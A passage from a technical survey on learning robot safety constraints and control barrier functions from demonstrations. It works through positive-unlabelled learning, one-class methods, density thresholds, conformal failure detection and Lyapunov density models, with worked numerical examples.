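The training loss for a barrier function needs a label for each state, but a route the demonstrator passed up shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe. Labelling every state on the route unsafe would mislabel four of the five cells on the first such route in the grid. Two of those four, B1 and B5, are also in the demonstration, so they would be labelled both safe and unsafe.

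Positive-unlabelled learning is designed for data like this, with one sample of known positives (the demonstrated states) and one unlabelled sample that mixes positives and negatives (the states on the routes the demonstrator passed up). *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train a classifier on these two samples.

Let $\pi$ be the share of safe states in the unlabelled sample. (It is a plain number here, unlike the action model of Castañeda and colleagues.) The classifier's expected loss, or risk, is

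$$R = \pi R_p^+ + (1-\pi) R_n^- ,$$

where $R_p^+$ is the average loss on safe states and $R_n^-$ the average loss on unsafe ones. There is no sample of unsafe states from which to estimate $R_n^-$. But the unlabelled sample consists of safe and unsafe states in known proportions, so subtracting the safe part leaves the unsafe part:

$$(1-\pi)R_n^- = R_u^- - \pi R_p^- .$$

Here $R_u^-$ is the average loss if every unlabelled state is treated as unsafe, and $R_p^-$ is the same for the demonstrated states. The risk becomes

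$$R = \pi R_p^+ + R_u^- - \pi R_p^- .$$

Suppose 70 percent of the unlabelled states are safe, and a classifier marks 95 percent of the demonstrated states and 72 percent of the unlabelled states as safe. If it is equally accurate on safe states in both samples, safe states account for 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 of those 72 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must be unsafe states that it wrongly marked as safe.

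The subtraction goes wrong when a large network memorises the data. If it calls every demonstrated state safe and every unlabelled state unsafe, the estimated share of missed unsafe states is 0 − 70 = −70 percent. That is impossible, but training would reward it. Kiryo and colleagues therefore do not let this part fall below zero:

$$\tilde R = \pi R_p^+ + \max\{0,\; R_u^- - \pi R_p^-\} .$$

When the difference becomes negative on a batch of data, their algorithm takes a step that raises it. They tested it on distinguishing even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The corrected version ended with a lower risk on new digits than both the uncorrected version and an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

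Kiryo and colleagues assume that $\pi$ is known. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) explains that $\pi$ cannot be learned by minimising the estimated risk, because setting $\pi = 1$ and calling everything safe brings that risk to zero, which gives the constant barrier function again. The designer has to estimate in some other way what fraction of the passed-up routes is dangerous.

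The formula also assumes that the safe states in the unlabelled sample follow the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The routes the demonstrator passed up fit this assumption poorly, because they lead through places the demonstrator did not visit. In the first demonstration on the grid, the robot never enters B2 or B4, so nothing distinguishes these harmless cells from B3.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) makes a similar assumption but uses a simpler method. It trains an ordinary classifier to separate demonstrated states from unlabelled ones, then lowers the classifier's threshold. If a fraction $f$ of the safe states are labelled, the classifier's score is $f$ times the probability that a state is safe, so the threshold should be $0.5f$ instead of 0.5. Peng and Billard tuned $f$, and their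 thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to $f$ values of 0.4 and 0.6.

### Picking out the reliable unsafe states

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption about distributions, which they consider potentially unrealistic. They first look for unlabelled states that are almost certainly unsafe, and then train an ordinary classifier on those and the demonstrations. One round goes as follows:

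1. Train a controller to pursue the task while avoiding the region currently believed to be unsafe.
2. Run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations, and keep only the runs that achieve a higher reward than the demonstrator did.
3. For each state on those runs, compute the average distance to its $k$ nearest demonstrated states. If this exceeds a threshold $d_r$, treat the state as unsafe.
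4. Train a classifier to separate these states, and those found in earlier rounds, from the demonstrated ones.

The classifier then defines the region that the controller must avoid in the next round. The threshold would leave a gap where demonstrations pass close to the true boundary, so the method also adds the state from each run nearest to the unsafe states already found.

In one test, the tip of a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without entering tall cylinders, with ten demonstrations to learn from. The learned region included 94.2 percent of the truly unsafe space, but only 47.6 percent of the learned region was truly unsafe. It was therefore about twice as large as the real one and wrongly forbade a lot of safe space. A controller trained to avoid it did well on safety, violating the true constraint in 0.47 percent of time steps.

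The threshold $d_r$ is a guess about how far the demonstrator stayed from danger, much like the radius $\epsilon$ of the balls in the shell method. Peng and Billard acknowledge that performance can depend strongly on it. They used 0.12 for a task in two dimensions and 0.03 for a similar task in three. For a simulated running robot with 18 coordinates, where distance has no clear meaning, they rescaled the coordinates and set the threshold by assuming that about 80 percent of the states visited by an unconstrained controller were unsafe.

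The method still has an advantage over the shell, because it can label a state unsafe only if the state lies on a more rewarding route. If the task in the garage is to get close to the wall, no good route leads backwards, so the method doesn't label the harmless floor beyond 8.3 metres as unsafe.

### Labelling new runs with a learned constraint

Yang and Sibai, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, adapt this comparison to barrier functions. They use a known reference controller instead of a cost function, and assume that the demonstrator departed from it only for safety. Their algorithm alternates between the barrier function $h$ and a separate constraint function $\hat c$, which scores how likely a state is to be off limits:

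1. Simulate the reference controller from random starting states.
2. Label each visited state unsafe if $\hat c$ is at or above a threshold $\delta$, and safe otherwise. Train $h$ on these labels.
3. Simulate the reference controller again, now with a safety filter based on $h$.
4. Train $\hat c$ towards 1 on the states from these filtered runs and towards −1 on the demonstrated states.

At the start $\hat c$ is zero everywhere, so every label is "safe" and the filter lets the controller drive into obstacles. The demonstrations go around them, so step 4 raises $\hat c$ inside the obstacles, which gives the next round some unsafe labels.

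Step 4 uses a squared loss. If the filtered runs visit a small region $n_f$ times and the demonstrations visit it $n_d$ times, the loss there is $n_f(1-\hat c)^2 + n_d(1+\hat c)^2$, and a flexible enough network minimises it with

$$\hat c = \frac{n_f - n_d}{n_f + n_d} .$$

A region that only the filtered runs visit scores 1, and one that the filtered runs and the demonstrations visit equally often scores 0. With $\delta = 0.6$, which Yang and Sibai used in two of their four tests, a state counts as unsafe when the filtered runs visit it at least four times as often as the demonstrations. With $\delta = 0.3$, the threshold drops to slightly less than twice as often.

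This avoids the mistake of labelling whole routes as unsafe, provided the demonstrations are varied. The harmless cells B2 and B4 get low scores only if demonstrations of other trips pass through them. Yang and Sibai therefore require demonstrations that cover most of the safe states, and recorded 150 runs with different starts and goals for their simplest test.

The threshold also depends on how much data the designer simulates, because the loss sums over the states instead of averaging them. Doubling the number of filtered runs doubles $n_f$, so a region with a ratio of 2.5 to 1 then has a ratio of 5 to 1 and changes from safe to unsafe at $\delta = 0.6$, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

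They found that the results are highly sensitive to $\delta$ and suggest trying values between 0 and 1 on validation data. Comparing these values by collision rate requires knowing what counts as a collision, but the method is meant for problems where the failure set is unspecified.

Retraining $h$ in every round is slow, so when there are few controls, Yang and Sibai train it only in the last round. Until then, they search a grid of actions for those whose next state $\hat c$ accepts, and choose the one closest to the reference controller's action. In the last round, they label runs of the unfiltered reference controller, because the filtered runs contain few unsafe states by then. In most of their tests, the resulting filters had fewer collisions than those from edge labelling or simulated actions. The approach builds on a proof that an ideal constraint function marks exactly the states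 from which failure is unavoidable.

Once the filter works well, neither the filtered runs nor the demonstrations enter the obstacle, so nothing in the new data keeps $\hat c$ high there, and it can fall. Peng and Billard call this constraint forgetting. They observed it in an earlier method, whose controller moved back into an area it had learned to avoid. To prevent this, they store some of the most clearly unsafe states from each round and keep training on them. Yang and Sibai's algorithm, as written, updates $\hat c$ with only the latest filtered runs, so it may have the same problem.

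### Treating all of the learner's runs as unsafe

In adversarial imitation learning, a learner practises a task while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The learner earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, by Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, builds the discriminator out of a barrier function. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, its score is

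$$q_h(s,s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s)) .$$

This is the derivative condition for a machine that moves in steps, so a move satisfies it when the score is zero or more. Training raises the score on demonstrated moves and lowers it on the learner's. It also pushes $h$ above zero on demonstrated states and below zero on every state the learner visits. An added penalty keeps the slope of the score close to 1 to limit how steep it can be between examples.

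These unsafe labels are often roughly right early in training, because an untrained learner runs into walls. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe the rule as a simplifying assumption.

Three existing imitation methods were tested with the barrier function added, in a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Imitation method | Collisions without barrier function (%) | Collisions with it (%) | Average reward without it | Average reward with it |
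|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5 | 0 | −0.030 | 0.300 |
| MPAIL | 12.3 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.338 |
| AIRL | 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.264 |

GAIL and AIRL train a controller directly, while MPAIL plans ahead with a model. The GAIL figure varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points. MPAIL's improvement is more convincing, but its average reward fell by about a quarter.

They then tested GAIL and MPAIL on a one-tenth-scale car, with five trials in each of four obstacle arrangements. Without the barrier function, GAIL collided in 10 of 20 trials and MPAIL in 6, and neither reached the goal. With it, neither collided, and GAIL reached the goal once and MPAIL 13 times.

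Twenty trials without a collision are encouraging but can't establish a low collision rate, since a car that collides in 10 percent of trials would still have a 12 percent chance of completing 20 without a collision. GAIL's single success also shows how little we can learn from a collision count alone. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute the failures partly to differences between the simulator and the real car.

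In the maze, the function could recognise a wall it had never seen because its input included the robot's position and a flag for whether the map showed an obstacle directly beneath the robot. Only a clumsy learner is ever on an occupied cell, so the flag is an easy way to tell it from a careful demonstrator. A robot without an obstacle map would have to learn the difference from less direct information.

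Once the learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly, its unsafe labels fall on the demonstrated states and cancel the safe labels there, as can also happen with simulated actions. Vishwakarma and colleagues did see the scores of the learner's moves rise towards zero during training.

They trained the discriminator on a buffer of stored moves, up to 200,000 in the maze for the version that plans ahead, and this probably helps. Suppose a share $m$ of the buffer comes from perfect imitation and the rest from earlier, clumsier runs. Writing $p_D$ for the density of the demonstrator's states and $p_{\text{old}}$ for that of the earlier runs, the safe labels outweigh the unsafe ones where

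$$p_D > m\,p_D + (1-m)\,p_{\text{old}}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p_D > p_{\text{old}} .$$

The old mistakes therefore still determine the boundary, however good the learner has become. But the difference between the two sides shrinks in proportion to $1-m$, so it is a tenth as large when 90 percent of the buffer is perfect imitation, and it disappears if the old runs drop out entirely.

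*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) had already identified this problem in ordinary adversarial imitation. Xu and Denil argue that the learner's runs should count as unlabelled, since a competent learner produces successes as well as failures. Otherwise, the discriminator is trained to separate two sets of equally good runs, and may do so using irrelevant differences such as the lighting in the images. They use the non-negative risk of Kiryo and colleagues and report large improvements over a strong version of GAIL on robot manipulation from images. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) applies the same technique the other way round, treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture because some of them may be bad.

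For a barrier function, subtracting the right share of demonstrated states would remove the perfect imitations from the unsafe examples and leave only $(1-m)\,p_{\text{old}}$. But $m$ grows as the learner improves, so a share that is right at the start of training is too low at the end. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021) studies how to handle changes in this share, but nobody seems to have tried such a method on barrier functions.

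### Detours that have nothing to do with danger

All of these methods depend on the demonstrator having no other reason to avoid the better route. Suppose row B is clear, but the demonstrator likes to drive along the windows in row A. The first demonstration would look the same, and the method would still infer that B2, B3 or B4 is unsafe. If the habit is consistent enough, the program will eventually report a harmless cell as certainly unsafe.

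An inconsistent habit is easier to detect. If the same demonstrator drives straight along row B on another day, that drive shows that all the row's cells are safe, but under the assumed cost the earlier detour implies that one of them is unsafe. No map fits both drives, so the designer learns that the assumed cost is wrong. A neural network trained on the same recordings would fit a compromise between them, and the designer would not be alerted to the contradiction.

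Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by ignoring routes with only slightly lower cost than the demonstration. If a demonstration has cost $c$ and may be up to a fraction $\delta$ (unrelated to Yang and Sibai's threshold) above the optimum, they keep only routes with cost below $c/(1+\delta)$. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees, Chou and colleagues treated routes with cost below $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe and gave those between $0.9c$ and $c$ a probability of being unsafe that fell from 1 to 0. The error was the highest of all their experiments, which they expected because some labels were likely to be wrong.

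An allowance like this can also discard real evidence of unsafe routes. Suppose a robot on a 10-metre trip must move half a metre sideways to avoid a pillar at the halfway point. Its route is 10.05 metres long, only 0.5 percent longer than the straight line through the pillar. An allowance of even 1 percent would exclude the straight line from the unsafe examples, and people probably stray from the shortest path by more than that out of habit alone.

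Yang and Sibai did not test demonstrators who deviate from the reference controller for reasons other than safety. Their demonstrator was the reference controller with a safety filter, so it deviated only to stay safe. They note that a demonstrator who departs from the reference controller within the safe set would make the learned constraint too conservative. Vishwakarma and colleagues likewise warn that their method may suppress safe behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations.

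Sometimes the designer wants the robot to learn a user's preferences. In another test by Peng and Billard, a robot arm could move at up to 0.58 m/s along each axis, but the demonstrator kept its speed below 0.19 m/s vertically and 0.48 m/s along one horizontal axis, to represent a user who prefers slower motion. After 30 demonstrations, the resulting controller broke these limits 3.47 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for an earlier method. This is a success if the robot is supposed to respect the user's wishes. But a safety filter built on the same labels would treat moving upwards at 0.3 m/s as unsafe and block it, even when moving up quickly is the only way to avoid a collision.

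The assumption can also leave dangers unlabelled. A hole in a corner of the floor gets no unsafe label if no efficient route passes over it, whereas a shell would at least mark the edge of the familiar area. Suppose the task in the garage is to stop at a line painted 3 metres from the wall. The demonstrators and any controller pursuing the same task will stop there, so no better route leads past the line. The method then produces no unsafe examples, and a barrier function that is a positive constant fits the data perfectly.

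## One-class methods that need no counterexamples

A one-class method learns what the recorded states have in common and treats anything sufficiently different as unsafe. It can still draw a boundary at the painted line where every driver stops. Tax and Duin (2001) explain that it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction, because the data support only one side of it. In practice, the designer sets the tightness by choosing a parameter.

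### Hyperplanes and balls

Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a function that is positive on a region containing most of the data and negative elsewhere. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, maps each state $x$ to a vector $\Phi(x)$ in a space with many dimensions. The computer never needs these vectors, only their inner products, which a formula called a kernel supplies. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

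$$k(x,y) = \Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y) = \exp\!\big(-\|x-y\|^2/2s^2\big),$$

which is 1 for identical states and almost 0 for states many widths $s$ apart.

The method then separates the $n$ mapped recordings from the origin with a hyperplane, by solving

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 - b + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge b - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $\xi_i$ measures how far recording $i$ lies on the wrong side. The learned function is $h(x) = w\cdot\Phi(x) - b$.

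The origin takes the place of the missing unsafe examples. With a Gaussian kernel, a state far from every recording has an inner product near zero with all of them, so $h$ is close to $-b$ there. Since $b$ is positive, $h$ is negative at such states, which rules out the positive constant that solved the earlier loss when its unsafe term was empty.

The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, limits the share of recordings left outside. Suppose $w$ is fixed and $b$ rises by a small amount. The second term of the objective falls by that amount, while the penalty rises by that amount times the number of recordings outside, divided by $\nu n$. Raising $b$ therefore lowers the objective until about $\nu n$ recordings are outside, and at the optimum no more than $\nu n$ are.

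Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a ball instead. With centre $m$ and radius $R$, the problem can be written as

$$\min_{m,R,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Phi(x_i)-m\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary. The kernel maps every state to a vector of length 1, so the mapped states lie on a sphere, and a ball cuts the same kind of cap from a sphere as a hyperplane does.

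The ball is easy to work out by hand if $\Phi(x)$ is the distance to the garage wall, because a ball in one dimension is an interval. As an example, we use the eleven recordings from 3 to 8 metres at half-metre steps.

| $\nu$ | $\nu n$ | Recordings left outside | Learned safe interval (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 of 11 | 3 to 8 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 3.5 to 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 to 7 |

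All eleven recordings are safe, so any left outside is wrongly labeled unsafe. The designer has in effect chosen the rate of this error without using the wall's position.

A very small $\nu$ makes the boundary sensitive to bad data, though it seems a natural choice when every demonstration is safe. Suppose a faulty sensor adds a twelfth recording at 0.5 metres. With $\nu = 0.05$, the interval stretches to 0.5–8 metres and includes the wall's danger zone. With $\nu = 0.2$, it runs from about 2.1 to 7.5 metres, which stays just outside the 2-metre limit but excludes the harmless recording at 8 metres along with the faulty one.

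The kernel width $s$ matters at least as much as $\nu$. Suppose there are only two recordings, at 3 and 5 metres. By symmetry they get equal weights, and both lie on the boundary, so

$$h(x) = \tfrac12\big[k(x,3)+k(x,5)\big] - \tfrac12\big[1+k(3,5)\big].$$

At 4 metres, halfway between them, $h$ is about +0.04 if $s$ is 1 metre and about −0.36 if $s$ is half a metre. The sign changes at a width of about 0.91 metres. Even if someone had parked a bicycle there, the kernel width alone would determine whether the filter treated that spot as safe.

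### Density thresholds and the reference distribution

Another approach estimates the density of recordings across the state space and calls a state safe where the density exceeds a threshold. One estimate centers a small bell curve on every recording and sums the curves. The one-class support vector machine reduces to this when $\nu = 1$, because every recording then has the same weight. A second estimate uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest recording, which is short where data are dense. With $k = 1$ and a cutoff of $\epsilon$, this gives the same union of balls that Robey and colleagues use as their demonstrated region.

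Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, look for the smallest set that contains at least a fraction $\beta$ of the data distribution. This set is always a region where the density is above some level, so choosing $\beta$ sets the density threshold. If $\beta = 0.95$, up to 5 percent of ordinary safe states fall outside the set.

But "smallest" requires a way of measuring size, and density is always density relative to something. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make this explicit with a reference distribution. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the densities of the recordings and of the reference distribution. A state counts as normal if

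$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} > c .$$

Now build an artificial classification problem. Draw a share $1/(1+c)$ of the examples from the data and label them safe, and draw the remaining $c/(1+c)$ from the reference distribution and label them unsafe. The probability that an example at $x$ carries the safe label is

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + c\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)} ,$$

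which exceeds one half exactly when the density ratio exceeds $c$. The best classifier for the artificial problem therefore has the same boundary as the density threshold. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that the equivalence holds in the limit: a sequence of learned functions approaches the lowest possible classification error if and only if its safe regions approach the true density region.

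This lets a designer compare two one-class methods without data from real failures. The true density region is unknown, so nobody can directly measure how far a learned region is from it, but the designer can estimate the classification error from held-out recordings and samples from the reference distribution. The comparison only tests how well each method recovers the chosen density region, and a method could recover that region perfectly even if it includes a wall.

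The equivalence also means that a one-class method makes an assumption about where unsafe states lie. Davenport and colleagues call the reference distribution a prior on the distribution of anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues note that common density estimates, such as bell-curve and nearest-neighbour estimates, implicitly take this distribution to be uniform. Using one of these estimates therefore amounts to assuming that unsafe examples are spread evenly across the whole space, although none are drawn.

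Suppose the garage recordings are spread evenly from 3 to 8 metres, so their density is 0.2 per metre. If the reference distribution is uniform from 0 to 10 metres, its density is 0.1 per metre. The ratio is 2 throughout the recorded range and 0 elsewhere, so with $c = 1$ the safe region is 3 to 8 metres. Suppose instead that the designer thinks danger is concentrated near the wall, and spreads 60 percent of the reference distribution evenly between 2 and 4 metres and the rest evenly over the other 8 metres. Between 3 and 4 metres the ratio drops to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so that stretch becomes unsafe and the boundary moves from 3 to 4 metres, even though the recordings and the threshold haven't changed.

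The choice of coordinates can have the same effect. A camera might report how large the wall marker appears, which is proportional to one divided by the distance. Measured by marker size, the recordings are sparsest close to the wall, where a small change in distance changes the size a lot. A method that discards the sparsest 20 percent would drop everything from 3 to 4 metres. Measured in metres, the same recordings are equally dense everywhere, so there is no reason to discard one end rather than the other.

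The two approaches are equivalent in principle, but the two-class version may work better in practice. Davenport and colleagues compared the one-class support vector machine with a two-class version trained on artificial samples, on five benchmark datasets with 2 to 20 coordinates. The two-class version consistently performed better, partly, they suggest, because its error is easier to estimate. On some datasets it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on real anomalies, so a uniform reference distribution is often a reasonable guess. However, none of the datasets came from a controlled machine, and a reference controller that heads for a particular obstacle does not produce failures uniformly.

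Uniform samples also become useless in high dimensions. If the data fill half the width of a box in each of 20 coordinates, they occupy about one millionth of its volume, and nearly all the samples land too far away to affect the boundary. Davenport and colleagues therefore draw samples from balls around the recordings, with a radius equal to the average distance to the tenth nearest neighbour. They then thin out the samples to space them evenly. This puts the samples close to the data, much as simulating one unlikely action does.

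### Combining safe policies

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not require choosing a reference distribution, kernel or distance. It constructs a provably safe set, even when the demonstrators have different or unknown goals. The set contains policies (rules for choosing actions) rather than states.

The designer first lists features of driving that might matter, such as time spent above the speed limit or time spent close behind another car. Let $F(\pi)$ be the list of expected totals of these features under policy $\pi$, with later moments counting for less. Lindner and colleagues assume that each safety constraint puts a limit on a weighted sum of the features:

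$$J_j(\pi) = \phi_j\cdot F(\pi) \le \xi_j .$$

The weights $\phi_j$ and limits $\xi_j$ are unknown. Suppose policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfy the constraint, and a third has feature totals $\lambda F(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)F(\pi_2)$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its cost is

$$\lambda J_j(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2) \le \xi_j ,$$

so it is safe too. The safe set is therefore convex in the space of feature totals, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It follows that every policy inside the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals, the smallest convex set containing them, is safe.

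For example, suppose one driver speeds for 10 seconds per trip and never tailgates, while another tailgates for 6 seconds per trip and never speeds. If both are acceptable, so is a policy that averages 5 seconds of speeding and 3 of tailgating, because a driver who tossed a coin before each trip to decide which of the two to imitate would have those averages.

They also proved that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, there are goals and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved optimally but that policy is unsafe.

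The argument does not work for single states. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with a pillar in the middle, and half the demonstrations pass it 1 metre to the left and half 1 metre to the right. The convex hull of the recorded positions includes the pillar. Choosing randomly between the two routes is still safe, because each trip follows one of them, but averaging their positions beside the pillar gives a point inside it.

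The proof would fail here if the only feature were the robot's sideways position. A policy of driving straight into the pillar has the same average sideways position as the coin toss, so it would fall inside the hull. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires hitting the pillar to be a weighted sum of the features, and it is not a weighted sum of sideways positions. Adding a feature that counts time spent inside the pillar would fix the problem, because every demonstration scores zero on it and so every policy in the hull must too. But the designer has to know where the pillar is to compute that feature.

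Lindner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-way intersection. The features included the car's position, its speed, and indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so they already covered the most important failures. The method learned from synthetic demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive the car straight through. With about 200 demonstrations it achieved high rewards and stayed safe, whereas methods that infer the demonstrators' rewards often produced unsafe driving. Sometimes the optimizer found no policy inside the hull, and the car defaulted to waiting in front of the intersection.

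In practice the feature totals have to be estimated from recorded runs, and the theorem asks for a lot of them. To keep the constraint violation below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, each demonstrator's policy needs more than

$$\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

runs, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of constraints, $k$ the number of demonstrators and $\gamma$ the discount on later moments. With 10 features, 5 constraints, 200 demonstrators, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to almost 50,000 runs per demonstrator. The guarantee also concerns averages. If the unknown constraint permits one crash in a thousand trips, a policy that crashes that often is "safe", while a barrier function is supposed to rule out the crash itself.

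### Setting the threshold from safe runs

Conformal calibration offers a more principled way to choose the threshold of a one-class score than guessing $\nu$ or $c$. It requires a set of safe runs that played no part in training. The designer computes the score at every step of each run, with higher values meaning less familiar, and keeps the highest value from each run. With $n$ runs and a target false-alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the

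$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil\text{-th smallest}$$

of these $n$ maxima.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the largest of the 19 runs' maximum scores. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any score and any distribution of runs. With only 18 calibration runs, the threshold would have to be the nineteenth smallest of 18 values, so no finite threshold can give the guarantee.

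The 5 percent is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. A particular set of 19 may contain only low scores. The chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10 percent is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14 percent.

This calibration uses no failures, so it cannot limit how many failures are missed. Suppose the score is a random number generated once for each run. Calibration would still make 5 percent of safe runs raise an alarm, as intended, but 95 percent of failures would go unnoticed. A more realistic score, such as how jerkily the car moves, would miss any car that drives smoothly into the wall. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states the bound as a limit on the chance of wrongly flagging a new successful run.

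A single fixed threshold can work poorly for a task with several phases. A robot arm's scores may normally be high while it grips an object and low while it approaches, so a threshold high enough to allow normal gripping would miss a strange approach. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) varies the threshold over the course of the task by computing the average score of the successful runs at each moment and adding a band of calibrated width.

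*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a failure detector that needs successful runs and a written description of the task, but no examples of failure. One of its two monitors checks whether the robot's planned actions agree with those it planned shortly before, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress from video. Together they detected over 97 percent of failures in simulated and real tasks where a robot moved around and handled objects.

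That is a strong result for a system built from successes, but the second monitor also relies on considerable knowledge of failure from the task description and the vision-language model's training. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model for the opposite purpose. It flags anomalies with a conformal threshold, then uses the model to discard harmless ones, such as a change in the background. In both systems, a model trained on other data provides the evidence about failure that the successful demonstrations lack.

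False alarms can also be far more common than the target rate. In the real-robot tests of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one detector raised an alarm in 60.2 percent of successful runs. This is probably because the test runs differed from the calibration runs, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

A safety filter creates such a difference by design, because it is calibrated on runs from a careful demonstrator but corrects a reference controller that goes to different places. A filter that would intervene in only 5 percent of the demonstrator's runs may intervene in nearly every run of the reference controller, and the calibration can't show which interventions are necessary.

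### Adding dynamics to a density

A density threshold does not by itself give a barrier function, even if every state above the threshold is safe, because every action available in some of those states may lead below it. Suppose the recordings show cars approaching a wall at 10 m/s and braking hard at the end. The approach always looks the same, so its states have high density. Each driver brakes at a slightly different point and with different force, so the braking states are spread thinly and may fall below the threshold. If they do, a filter that enforces the threshold would let the car hold its speed until it reached the last high-density state, where every action would lead below the threshold.

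Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by scoring each action by the least familiar situation it will eventually lead to. Let $P(x,u)$ be the density of the recorded pairs of states and actions. Their score is

$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\; -\log P(x_t,u_t) .$$

A moment on the path is unfamiliar when $-\log P$ is high. The maximum picks out the least familiar moment, and the minimum corresponds to a controller that chooses its later actions as well as possible.

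Suppose action A has a density of 0.3 but leads to a state where the highest density of any action is 0.01, and later steps need not go lower. Action B has a density of 0.1 and can be repeated forever at that density. With a threshold of 0.05, a density check accepts both actions and ranks A higher. Using natural logarithms, $G$ is 4.6 for A and 2.3 for B, and the threshold becomes $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$, so only B passes.

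To compute $G$, one starts with $G = -\log P$ and repeats the update

$$G(x,u) \leftarrow \max\big\{-\log P(x,u),\; \min_{u'} G(x',u')\big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. In the example the first update already raises A's score from 1.2 to 4.6. Dangers further away take more updates to work their way back.

From any state-action pair with $G \le -\log c$, some next action keeps $G$ at or below its current value, which a density does not guarantee. The controller can therefore stay above density $c$ forever, and $-\log c - G$ behaves like a barrier function for a discrete-time system. It is nonnegative on the permitted pairs, and some action always prevents it from falling.

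An ordinary density threshold can fail even when the planner looks a few steps ahead. Kang and colleagues proved that for any planning horizon, there is a dataset on which this approach leads the system to a state where every action has arbitrarily low density, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density exactly. The failure only requires such a state to lie one step beyond the horizon.

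In experiments, they learned the density, $G$ and the best next action from a fixed set of recorded transitions. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop to a target. With the loosest threshold, the robot fell over because the planner relied on its model where the model was wrong. With an intermediate threshold it hopped to the target, and with the strictest it stood still. The designer still has to choose the threshold $c$, and the density alone does not show which values will make the robot fall or stand still.

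The theory also discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$ to make learning errors manageable, which weakens the guarantee over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.05$, it guarantees only that some sequence of actions keeps the probability of the state and action above about 0.0003 at step 100, before allowing for learning errors.

Kang and colleagues say they aim to keep a learned controller in familiar states, where it is reliable, which is a different goal from avoiding physical harm. The two goals coincide only if the familiar states are safe. Castañeda and colleagues describe this work as an exception among density methods because it considers the long term, but they note that it did not extend to states compressed from camera images.

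### Labelling states with an out-of-distribution detector

A one-class score can also help to label data whose safety is unclear. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) considers recordings in which some runs end in a collision. The collision is unsafe and the successful runs are safe, but the second or so before the collision is ambiguous, because the recording does not show when in that stretch the crash became unavoidable.

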